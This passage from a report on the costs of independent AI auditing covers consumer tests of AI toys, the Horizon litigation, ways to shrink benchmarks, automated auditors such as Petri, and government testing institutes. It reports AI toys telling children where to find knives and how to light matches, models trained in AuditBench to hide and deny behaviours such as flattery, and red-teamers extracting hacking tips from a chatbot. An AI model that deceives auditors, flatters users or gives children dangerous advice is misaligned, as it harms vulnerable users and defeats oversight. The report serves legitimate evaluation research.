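The volunteers could show that prices differed but not how the software chose them. Instacart said it assigned prices at random, without using personal information. The researchers' data fit this account, because age, income, race, sex and use of Instacart made no clear difference to the prices people saw. But the test had fewer than 200 shoppers, so it could have missed a small effect. In their presentation *Same Cart Different Price*, Gardner and Gedye (2026) point out that Eversight's patents describe grouping customers by age, income and past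 purchases. Instacart replied that the patents use broad language to keep its options open. Settling whether the software used personal information to choose prices would require the company's internal records.

The other test cost even less to set up. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) spent $494 on four toys with built-in AI chatbots for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund. One couldn't stay online long enough for a full test. The researchers asked the other three about weapons, drugs and sex, and checked whether the toys discouraged them from leaving.

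The worst results came from Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. It told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. When they switched it to a model from Mistral, a French AI company, it explained how to light a match. It also discussed sexual subjects in depth.

Within days, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the maker of the Kumma bear, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), and FoloToy stopped selling the bear. Kumma was back on sale by December. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that PIRG retested it and found that it no longer explained how to light matches.

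The test clearly made this toy safer, but it required little of OpenAI, which enforced an existing policy against a much smaller customer. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, told reporters that removing one product was "far from a systemic fix" (CNN, *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM*, 2025).

### Why cheap tests worked

All these audits looked for harm that anyone could see in a product's output, such as a wrong label or a higher price. The products were on public sale, so the testers didn't need permission. The testers also had a clear standard for judging the results, since few people would defend a teddy bear that tells a child where to find knives. Journalists could explain the problem in a sentence.

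The testers also had advantages that took years to build. Consumer Reports could email members who had already taken part in its research. PIRG was publishing its 40th annual report on toys. Buolamwini worked at MIT and Gebru at the research arm of Microsoft, one of the companies they tested. If two researchers spent a month on the toys, their labour would be worth $48,000 at METR's rate, almost 100 times what the toys cost. A new group could easily buy four toys but might struggle to find researchers or get press coverage.

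Successful tests are also easier to remember than tests that changed nothing. Casper and three co-authors found a documented company response to only 25 of 179 significant findings about frontier models. Those findings came from a different kind of testing, but the low response rate is a reason not to treat Gender Shades as typical.

Cheap tests are much weaker evidence for claims about how often something happens. Murray and colleagues warn that the toys gave different answers to the same question and that the published answers are only a sample. One bad answer proves that a toy can fail. But if the researchers had held 100 conversations without a bad answer, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 3%.

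Other barriers keep outsiders from testing some claims. They can't test a model that a company uses only internally unless the company gives them access. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires specialists, and often a version of the model with its safeguards off. Publicity made the cheap audits effective, but here it can also be harmful, because a convincing public demonstration might teach people how to make the weapon.

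### What it costs to go to court

A court can order a company to hand over evidence that an outsider could never buy, but getting and using that evidence is expensive. In disclosure, which Americans call discovery, each side gives the other its relevant documents, and someone has to read them. An expert witness then has to explain the technical evidence to the court. If the documents aren't enough, an expert may need to examine the code or the model.

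Suppose someone challenges an automated decision in a fairly small case. The table prices the technical work at $150 an hour.

| Work | Assumed time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 10,000 documents | 2 minutes each, or 333 hours | $50,000 |
| Writing an expert report and giving evidence | 4 weeks, or 160 hours | $24,000 |
| Examining the code or model | 6 weeks, or 240 hours | $36,000 |
| Total | 733 hours | $110,000 |

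This doesn't include the challenger's lawyers. In England, the losing side usually has to pay much of the winner's costs too. Suppose faulty software has cost someone £50,000, the case would cost them £100,000, and the company would spend £200,000 defending it. If the loser pays everything, winning brings in £50,000 and losing costs £300,000. With *p* as the chance of winning, the case is worth bringing only if

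*p* × £50,000 > (1 − *p*) × £300,000

so the challenger has to be at least 86% sure of winning. Few people could be that sure before seeing the company's documents.

### The Horizon litigation

The litigation over Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, shows how large these costs can get even with ordinary software. Horizon reported false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people.

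In 2017, Alan Bates and a group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. The High Court considered their contracts first and then whether Horizon was reliable. In a judgment published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), the judge explains that both sides needed time for disclosure and that he had allowed each side one IT expert. The experts still had to deal with hundreds of thousands of documents, and the claimants' expert wrote two reports totalling more than 500 pages. Spending one minute on each of 200,000 documents would take about 3,300 hours and cost $500,000 at METR's rate.

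The Post Office agreed to settle in December 2019, shortly before the court published its judgment on Horizon. The judge found many problems with the system and ruled for the subpostmasters. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) conclude in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that a party needs a realistic case and careful evidence from experts and other witnesses. Green had represented the claimants.

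But the claimants kept little of the money. According to Central FM's *Post Office hero Bates lands seven figure Horizon payout*, the settlement was worth £58 million, and legal fees left the group with £12 million. Law Gazette reported that Bates told a parliamentary committee that £46 million had gone on costs and each victim got around £20,000. Costs therefore took about four fifths of the settlement, or £83,000 per claimant.

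That £46 million was more than both sides' combined legal bills, which Better Retailing's *Post Office admits 'mistakes' and settles Horizon case for over £57m* put at nearly £40 million. The difference probably went to the investors who had funded the case, as their return. Without outside funding, the subpostmasters could hardly have sued as a group. Suing alone would have been even harder, because each would have needed much the same evidence about Horizon.

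The case achieved far more than the settlement. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by law in 2024. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry notes that the claimants had recovered only a fraction of their losses. Ministers promised them more money in March 2022, but the scheme took another year to open. The lawyers who run the compensation schemes had cost £126.1 million by June 2026, more than twice the settlement, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). An honest technical review when the first false shortfalls appeared would almost certainly have cost far less.

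New cases are still expensive. Lee Castleton, a former subpostmaster, is suing the Post Office and Fujitsu, the company that supplied Horizon. He says the Post Office made a false claim against him in 2006 and obtained its judgment dishonestly. His lawyers complain in Post Office Scandal's *Claimants Skeleton Argument* (2026) that Fujitsu indicated legal costs of £700,000 for considering his claim, before responding to it.

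### The presumption that computers work

When the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, the law of evidence also favoured it. Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless someone shows that it may not have been. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a 1984 Act used to require anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the Law Commission's advice, and the presumption replaced it in 2000.

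A defendant who produces evidence of a fault can shift the burden back to the prosecution. But a subpostmaster saw only a shortfall on a screen, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could explain it. The presumption therefore requires the first piece of evidence to come from the person least able to get it.

The Justice Gap disputes that the change in the law explains the convictions. It argues that allowing computer evidence in court is different from proving it accurate, and asks why defence lawyers failed to challenge that evidence. The question is fair, because a lawyer could at least have asked for Horizon's fault records. But 555 people needed years of litigation and £46 million to establish what was wrong with the system, so a single defendant would have had little chance of doing the same.

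In January 2025, the government asked whether the presumption was still suitable. It suggested that any new rule should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, and gave accounting systems and automated fraud or plagiarism detectors as examples. The rule would not cover text messages or breathalyser readings. The government worried about the effect on the courts, because prosecutors use computer evidence in huge numbers of cases. Academics at Probable Futures warned in their response that the necessary expertise, including training for judges, can be costly.

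Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform, citing a bug in the court service's own IT that made evidence disappear or seem to disappear. Computer Weekly reported that the rules on evidence had not changed after the scandal. However, Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes a minister, Lord Stockwood, as saying that work was under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion".

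The presumption could be even harder to rebut for AI. An expert can sometimes trace an accounting error to a particular piece of code, but a neural network's mistake may have no such cause. The vendor may also have replaced the model before the trial, and the expert would need the old version to reproduce the decision.

Challengers can sometimes contest a system without examining its model. The two Argentine groups that challenged facial recognition in Buenos Aires won partly because court-ordered examinations showed that the city had searched for people who weren't fugitives. That evidence was about how the city used the system, so nobody had to explain how the software recognised a face. A litigant with little money may do better to ask for records of what a system did than for access to the system itself.

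### The legal risk of testing

Outsiders who test a system instead of going to court may still face legal action. Testing can break a company's terms of service or, in the United States, risk prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Gender Shades reduced this risk by using the products as any paying software developer would.

Even if nobody sues, a company can close a tester's account. If it does so halfway through the 30,000-run test for leaked card numbers, the tester has already spent about $27,500 and has completed only 15,000 runs. If none of those runs leaked a card number, they support a claim of fewer than 1 leak in 5,000 runs, not the 1 in 10,000 that the developer promised.

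*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and others, proposes two voluntary commitments for companies. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action if they test in good faith and in the public interest, and follow established practice for reporting security flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop companies from closing researchers' accounts for such work. Together, these would remove much of the risk to researchers at almost no cost to them.

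Deciding who is acting in good faith is hard. A researcher who tests whether a model will help with a cyberattack may send the same questions as a criminal, and companies have good reason to block criminals. But Longpre and colleagues insist that the decision must not be "at the sole discretion" of the company, as it was under Meta's and Anthropic's terms at the time. Otherwise, a company could withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

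Testers can show good faith by giving companies time to respond before publishing their results. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, and Gender Shades used a version of it. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ received the paper, with the company names removed, 52 days before the *New York Times* reported the results. In 2025, Longpre and other researchers proposed a similar system for flaws in general-purpose AI, with standard report forms, legal protection for researchers and a way to send each report to every company affected. Sending reports to every company would help in cases like the teddy bear, where FoloToy made the toy but OpenAI and Mistral made the models.

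Coordinated disclosure can make it harder for small groups to fund their next test. If the company quietly fixes the problem before publication, the group may lose the press attention that helps it raise money. A fixed publication date, like the one in security research, limits this risk because the company can't delay publication indefinitely.

Developers have agreed to much more with the embedded evaluators they chose themselves, but those agreements don't protect a journalist or a charity that tests a model uninvited.

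## Cheaper tests and shared audit tools

A journalist or charity that no developer has invited to test its system can cut the cost of a test by asking fewer questions, or by using software and results that someone else has paid for. Researchers have made some standard question sets up to 200 times cheaper to run this way, but the savings on agent tests are much smaller.

### How to shrink a question set

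A question that every model answers correctly doesn't help a tester compare them. Exam designers handle this problem with item response theory, a statistical account of how ability and difficulty together determine an answer. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a common version of it:

*P*(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With *a* = 1, a model two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance and a model two units below it has a 12% chance. With *a* = 3, the chance is 95% at one unit above the difficulty and 5% at one unit below.

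The information that a question provides about a model's ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the model's chance of answering correctly and *a* measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. For a given *a*, the information is greatest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. A question that the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly provides only about a fifth as much.

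Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used this theory to replace the 14,000 multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, with 100. Their version allows for several kinds of ability, but the steps are simple:

1. Take the answers of about 300 models that have already done the whole test, and estimate the properties of each question from them.
2. Sort the questions into 100 groups with similar properties, and keep the most typical question from each.
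3. Give a new model those 100 questions, and weight each answer by the size of its group.
4. Use the formula to predict the model's answers to the other 13,900 questions, and blend that prediction with the weighted score.

The estimates were off from the full score by about 2 percentage points on average. Among 99 models, the error exceeded 4 points only once, for a model that did extremely badly. For a model that gets half the questions right, an estimate from 100 randomly picked questions would be off by about 4 points on average, and a tester would need about 400 questions to reduce that to 2.

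Hofmann and colleagues choose questions during the test, as some computerised exams do. After each answer, they update their estimate of the model's ability, then ask whichever question provides the most information at that level. On MMLU, this method gave steadier and more valid results than random sampling with 50 times as many questions.

Later work found less benefit from careful selection. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough*, compared methods on 70 benchmarks. When they kept a tenth of the questions in the text benchmarks, the tinyBenchmarks method was off by 3.3 points on average and random sampling by 3.2. The weakness of random sampling is that it is occasionally far off. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so an unusually easy sample raises nearly all their scores, and testing more models doesn't reveal the error. To reduce this risk,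 Ling and colleagues run a few cheap models on a larger pool of questions and draw many random samples from it. They then keep the sample on which those models' scores best match their scores on the pool.

Choosing questions carefully can also fail on the models that challengers most want to test. *tinyBenchmarks* itself warns of errors if models' abilities rise quickly. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) used weaker models' results to choose questions, then tested only the strongest 30% of models. Random selection beat all but one of the more elaborate methods.

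### Spending more only on the best models

Another way to save money is to start with a rough test. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to HELM, Stanford's broad collection of language tests. A new model gets a few questions to find its approximate rank. Testing can stop there if the model is near the bottom, but a model near the top gets more questions because readers care most about the order of the best models.

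This cut the computing needed by a factor of 100 to 200, with only small changes to the ranking. A 200-fold reduction would lower the cost of testing HELM's most expensive commercial model from $10,926 to about $55.

Part of the saving was possible because HELM's ranking was already imprecise. Even with the full number of questions, models next to each other in the ranking often swapped places when Perlitz and colleagues drew a different set. They also found that the ranking depended heavily on which subjects HELM included, so testers should remove questions rather than whole subjects.

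### Why agent tests shrink less

A shortened test's precision depends more on how many questions remain than on what share the tester removes. A hundred questions are less than 1% of MMLU, but Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, has only 89 tasks. Each task also takes many steps, and the result depends on the agent's scaffold as well as its model.

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) kept only the tasks that earlier agents had solved 30% to 70% of the time. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks in seven benchmarks, making the tests roughly two to three times cheaper. For agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, the best selection method on each benchmark still ranked about 90% of pairs correctly.

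The predicted scores were much less reliable than the rankings. For familiar kinds of agent, the best predictions explained 90% of the variation in full scores, but this fell to 65% with an unfamiliar scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, the set of website tasks, some predictions were less accurate than giving every agent the average score. An easy selection of tasks can raise all the scores without changing their order, which helps explain the difference.

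Someone also has to run the full test on five to ten agents to learn which tasks to keep, and on closer to 15 for stable results. Running one agent through all of GAIA cost a median of $140, and the filter saves about $70 of that. A tester who paid for ten full runs to set up the filter would need to test another 20 agents to recover the cost. Public results remove this cost for well-known benchmarks, but not for new private ones.

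Developers have far more past results to work with. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent at Meta whose full test had 519 questions and took about three hours. Using 287 earlier runs, the best method estimated the full score from 200 questions with an average error of about one point, compared with 1.8 points for random selection. So a shorter test can still estimate the full score well when the agent changes gradually and the tester has a long record of its results, but an outsider testing the agent for the first time would have no such record.

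Testers can also stop tasks early. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a program on more than 21,000 records of agents' work to predict whether an agent would succeed, and stopped the agent once the program was confident. In one example, an agent fixed a bug at step 23 and then spent 22 more steps checking it. Across three benchmarks, early stopping saved 13–26% of steps and changed agents' success rates by one or two points on average. If this saving is independent of Ndzomga's, using both methods might cut the cost of a typical test by about two-thirds. But early stopping would be a poor choice for a safety test, because an agent could still do something harmful in the skipped steps.

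When a test involves training a model, almost none of the computation can be cut. The Well requires 80 training runs of 12 hours each for every new model design, and the training can't be skipped because the test measures how well the design learns.

PaperBench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, has a version that costs about $4,200 instead of $9,500. It saves money by checking the agent's code without running it, so it can't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

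| Kind of test | Largest saving Hugging Face reports | Main obstacle to saving more |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | 100 to 200 times | Models of similar ability are hard to separate |
| Agent tasks | 2 to 3.5 times | There are few tasks, and each is long |
| Tests that train a model | Almost none | The training is what the test measures |

### A ranking can't rule out a rare failure

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) observes that research on smaller benchmarks mostly aims to preserve a ranking, estimate a score or reduce the number of runs. Proving that a failure almost never happens is a different task, and it can take many runs. A tester needs about 30,000 runs without a leak to support the claim that an agent leaks card numbers less than once in 10,000 runs. About 300 runs without a leak would only support a claim of less than once in 100.

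Choosing tasks carefully doesn't solve this, because the selection methods favour tasks on which models differ, and two agents that almost never leak will get the same result on nearly every task. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, *P*(1 − *P*) is about 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for a task that an agent has an even chance of passing. A filter like Ndzomga's would remove every task with such a low failure rate because agents nearly always pass.

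Statistical prediction doesn't remove the need for runs either. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) predicts how often a model will succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts, using only dozens or hundreds of samples. But the researchers couldn't draw enough samples to measure success rates below 1 in 10,000, so they couldn't check the method's accuracy for rarer events.

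A challenger who only wants to refute a safety claim can deliberately look for failures. This costs less but doesn't show how often they happen.

### Free testing software

To run even a small test, someone has to write code that sends tasks to the model, gives an agent its tools, scores the results and keeps a record. *Inspect*, free software that the UK AI Security Institute develops with the nonprofit Meridian Labs, does this and includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations. If an engineer would need two weeks to build an evaluation, using a ready-made one saves $12,000 at METR's rate of $150 an hour.

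Even when audit software is free, testers still have to pay to run the model. In June 2026, one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, cost $715 to $935 on three leading models, according to figures Shi and colleagues collected. Free software therefore helps most when a test is expensive to program but cheap to run.

### Using one model to test another

Automated auditors can also save people the work of thinking up test conversations and reading the results. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025 and used it on every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. In May 2026, Anthropic transferred Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

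A Petri audit uses three models. The tester describes a situation in a paragraph, such as a user in a manic episode who wants encouragement. An auditor model invents the details and talks to the target model for up to 30 turns. If the target resists, the auditor can go back and try another approach. A judge model then scores the conversation on up to 38 qualities, including deception and flattery.

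Petri comes with more than 170 situations. Running them all takes a few hours and, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, "a non-trivial API spend". With GPT-6 Astra in all three roles, 170 conversations would cost roughly $570 at September 2026 prices, including OpenAI's discount for text the model has already read. This estimate assumes that each turn adds 1,000 tokens, half from the auditor and half from the target. Hidden reasoning would raise the cost, and a cheaper auditor would lower it. At METR's rate, $570 pays for less than four hours of an expert's time.

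SimpleAudit, another free tool, fixes the situations, models and scoring rules in advance so that testers can compare runs. *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*, the paper describing the tool, reports that Petri uses about 1.7 times as many tokens per run.

Outsiders do use these tools. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) mentions an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, that used Petri as one component.

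### How much automated auditors find

Automated audits are cheap, but they often miss what they are meant to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring a country or flattering users, and to deny it when asked. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigate each one. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and an audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

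| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus records of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the target start its reply with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the target continue raw text outside a chat | 58.0% |

The techniques in the last two rows used another model to write many different prompts. Without that help, they did no better than ordinary chat. Petri's poor result is partly due to its standard situations, many of which gave the target a chance to commit sabotage. But with Petri's records, the investigator identified one behaviour, deferring to users, in 41 of 64 attempts instead of 17.

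These rates may be too low for today's tools, because a stronger model would probably make a better investigator. But allowing ten guesses is generous, because in a real audit nobody knows the right answer and someone would have to check all ten. The investigator would also produce ten guesses about a model with nothing hidden.

The best tools in the study didn't need access to the model's internals, which seems to help challengers who lack that access. Tools that used the internals helped on some models but were less successful overall. Ordinary customers may still be unable to use the best tools, however. Meridian Labs notes that many leading models no longer let users write the start of the reply, and completing raw text requires a way around the normal chat format. A challenger limited to ordinary chat would be closer to the 35.5% in the first row.

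Developers also have an advantage in making audits realistic. Anthropic had a model compare simulated coding sessions from Petri with real ones and choose the more realistic. The model chose the simulation 4.6% of the time, which rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real instructions, tools and code. A rate of 50% would mean that the model couldn't tell them apart. A business can supply such material for its own product, but a journalist testing that product usually can't.

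### Sharing results instead of repeating tests

Some tests don't need to be run again because their results are already public. Every Eval Ever is a free format and public database for test results. Each entry records who ran the test, which model they tested, the settings they used and how to read the score. It can also include the model's answer to every question. Software converts results from Inspect and other common tools into this format.

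Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) report in *Every Eval Ever* that the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks by May 2026. They estimate that rerunning the tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even before adding agents and repeated runs.

If a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist each pay $9,500 for a pass to get the same PaperBench result, they spend $38,000 in total. If one of them pays for the pass and publishes the full records, and the other three each spend a day checking those records at a cost of $1,200 each, the total is $13,100, about two thirds less.

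The three who reuse the result have to trust whoever ran the test, which is a problem if that was the developer. They could each rerun the test on two of the 20 papers, with no overlap, for another $2,850 in total. If the developer had falsified the results for five papers, they would have an 87% chance of picking at least one of those five. An agent's results also vary between honest attempts, so one mismatch would be a reason to investigate further but wouldn't prove fraud.

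The four could also spend the whole $38,000 on four passes and share them all. Each would then get four times as much evidence for its $9,500.

Ndzomga's study is a good example of reuse. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard published the result of every task, so Ndzomga could analyse its runs without paying for them again. Ndzomga, who also worked on the leaderboard, reached the study's $46,000 figure by adding up the costs of those runs, although Hugging Face describes it as the cost of an independent reproduction.

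Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more money than every method of shrinking tests combined. That claim seems too strong for agent tests, where Ndzomga's filter already saves about half the cost or more. But reuse also works for tests that involve training, which nobody has found a general way to shrink.

Old results are useful only if people know how the tester got them. Published MMLU scores for the model LLaMA 65B include 63.7 and 48.8, and the difference came from the testing software. In the Every Eval Ever database, 98% of entries omit the service or software that ran the model. When Batzner and colleagues repeated some of HELM's published tests, they found that one set of official scores was zero because the recorded answers were blank. They could find this only because HELM had published the individual answers.

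### Leaks and shared blind spots

Published questions and answers can leak into training data, and each leaked question distorts the score more when the test is shortened. If 100 questions stand in for 14,000, memorising one of them raises the estimated score by as much as memorising 140 questions in the full test. Hugging Face cites a review in which 12 of 17 agent benchmarks lacked an adequate set of private tasks to check for memorisation.

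Testers can reduce the problem by drawing a new random sample each time, so there is no short list to memorise. According to Ling and colleagues' results, they would lose little accuracy on average. Resampling doesn't help if the full set of questions has leaked, so testers still need some private questions, and they can't publish complete records of those.

Groups that use the same audit tool can make the same mistake and agree with one another even though they are all wrong. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examined a program that detects whether an agent recovers from a faulty tool. The program looked for the agent visibly repeating the step, so it missed cases in which the agent silently replaced the bad result. Those cases made up 10% to 85% of the classifiable faults, depending on the model.

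Automated auditors have similar problems. *Audit tools of the trade* found that the background material an auditor receives can change how often it brings out a behaviour. According to SimpleAudit's description, an auditor much stronger than its target can drive even safe models to the lowest scores, which hides the differences between them. Using more than one auditor and having people read some of the conversations can remedy this, but adds back part of the cost.

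The strongest reply to the worry about blind spots is that open tools are easier to correct. For example, users of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard can see that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench. A developer's private test could have the same fault for years without outsiders noticing.

Free tools also leave challengers dependent on the companies they want to test. The auditor and judge are usually commercial models, and Meridian Labs warns that providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests. A challenger can instead use a model with public weights as the auditor, but the developer of a commercial target model can still close the challenger's account.

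## Public evaluation bodies and public computing

Developers have more reason to cooperate with a government than with a journalist, whose account they can close with few consequences. Governments can also afford tests that most charities can't. Britain founded an institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries.

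### What four governments have built

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the clearest public accounts. DSIT, the British science ministry, allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million (about $80 million) a year after that until 2029/30. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million but did not specify the number of years. If AISI spent it over three years, its budget would rise to £100 million a year. DSIT (2026) reported in July that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and access agreements with the major frontier developers.

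AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It publishes many of its results, but The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

The same article puts the 2026 funding of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at about $10 million, an eighth of AISI's. CAISI also works through agreements with developers, and it has published evaluations of some Chinese models.

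The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the other two lack. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself and ask for access to the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission buys some of the expertise it needs to use these powers. In 2025, it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

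Singapore's institute is based in a university centre that received S$50 million of public money in 2022. The country also has an assurance programme for ordinary products. In a 2025 pilot, a foundation set up by the government paired organisations using generative AI with specialist testing firms, then published what the participants learned. This kind of testing is closer to what a hospital or employer needs than a bioweapons test is. But the organisations volunteered, so the pilot gave outsiders no way to challenge a company that didn't want to be tested.

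| | Public money | Power to demand a model | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £60 million a year, plus £120 million over an unstated period | None | Many results, but much research stays private |
| US CAISI | About $10 million in 2026 | Relies on agreements | Selected evaluations |
| EU AI Office | About €9 million for outside help, on top of its own staff | Yes, with fines | Has to protect trade secrets |
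| Singapore | S$50 million for the host centre in 2022 | Relies on volunteers | Findings from the pilot and joint tests |

Developers don't publish what they spend on testing, but the costs of individual investigations give a sense of scale. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had used at least $4.5 million of processor time by early August, nearly half of CAISI's budget for the year. The rigorous two-month inquiry that METR priced at more than $10 million would use up CAISI's entire budget. AISI could pay for fewer than eight such inquiries a year if it did nothing else.

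Public bodies also pay less for staff. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), while a year of expert work at METR's rate of $150 an hour would cost $300,000. According to The New York Times, many AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. A sense of public duty has been enough to recruit about a hundred people, but may not be enough to recruit several hundred.

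AISI warned in July that cheaper tests may understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). A government that underfunds its testers could therefore be falsely reassured.

### Which tests a government should run

No public body can test everything, so governments have to decide what to leave to private auditors. To inform that decision, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine existing audit systems, mostly American. The systems cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

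The paper compares them on seven criteria and gives each a rough measure.

| Criterion | Measure |
|---|---|
| How uncertain the risks are | Length of the international standards, and the share still in development |
| How badly third parties could suffer | Impact and likelihood in a national risk register |
| How much the public cares | Number of news results over five years |
| Size and concentration of the market | Revenue, and an index based on firms' market shares |
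| Cost of verifying a claim | How invasive the audit has to be |
| Sensitivity of the information | Official secrecy classification |
| Rarity of the skills | Market salary |

The decision then takes three steps. The first is to judge how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, or if checking them is costly and exposes secrets, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. A company should choose its own auditor only when the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. The second step is to identify who has the staff, skills and access to do the audit efficiently. Private firms are better suited to large numbers of audits that involve no secrets. The third step is to pick the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

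A nuclear cybersecurity audit is an example of a critical audit. An accident could be catastrophic, the information is secret and there are few operators, so public bodies judge the evidence themselves. Radio devices are numerous and much less dangerous, so private parties do most of the checking, and public bodies oversee those parties.

For advanced AI, this logic implies that public bodies would run the tests for critical risks that need grey-box or white-box access or involve sensitive information. Private firms, under public oversight, would handle company governance, most security audits and black-box benchmarks. Stein and colleagues think public bodies could manage their share because there are few frontier developers. A large jurisdiction such as the United States would still need hundreds of auditing staff, since a single threat might occupy up to a dozen people. They also expect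 that public bodies would learn by doing audits, write standards from what they learned, and could later leave more of the work to private auditors.

The argument is sensible, but its evidence shows only how governments have divided the work in other industries. The paper doesn't measure whether those audits were effective, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. Aviation is one of their examples of strong public involvement, yet the US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019. The staffing estimate is also rough. It is based on the American industry's 2024 size of $25 billion, so the same method would give a higher number for today's larger industry.

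The bigger difficulty is that the plan depends on access public bodies don't have. Stein and colleagues want governments to guarantee it by law. In May 2026, The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers received no information about how the leading models were trained. A few months later, Anthropic gave training metrics to METR, a private non-profit. METR therefore had more access to training information than AISI, the best-funded public institute, which is the reverse of what the paper recommends.

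### Access that depends on goodwill

AISI's voluntary access has sometimes been very good. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

Five months later, AISI temporarily lost that position. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days.

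AISI could presumably have tested the released models as a customer in the meantime, but only with their safeguards on. The episode is strong evidence that money alone does not decide who can test. AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget, yet a request from the US government was enough to put it behind the American reviewers.

British ministers have defended the voluntary approach. In March, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that working closely with developers allowed both sides to share information and had exposed a large number of vulnerabilities (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Xander Davies, who leads one of AISI's red teams, made a similar case to The New York Times after his team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. He said companies try to fix what the team finds and report back. A company that hands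 over a model only because the law requires it might well be less helpful.

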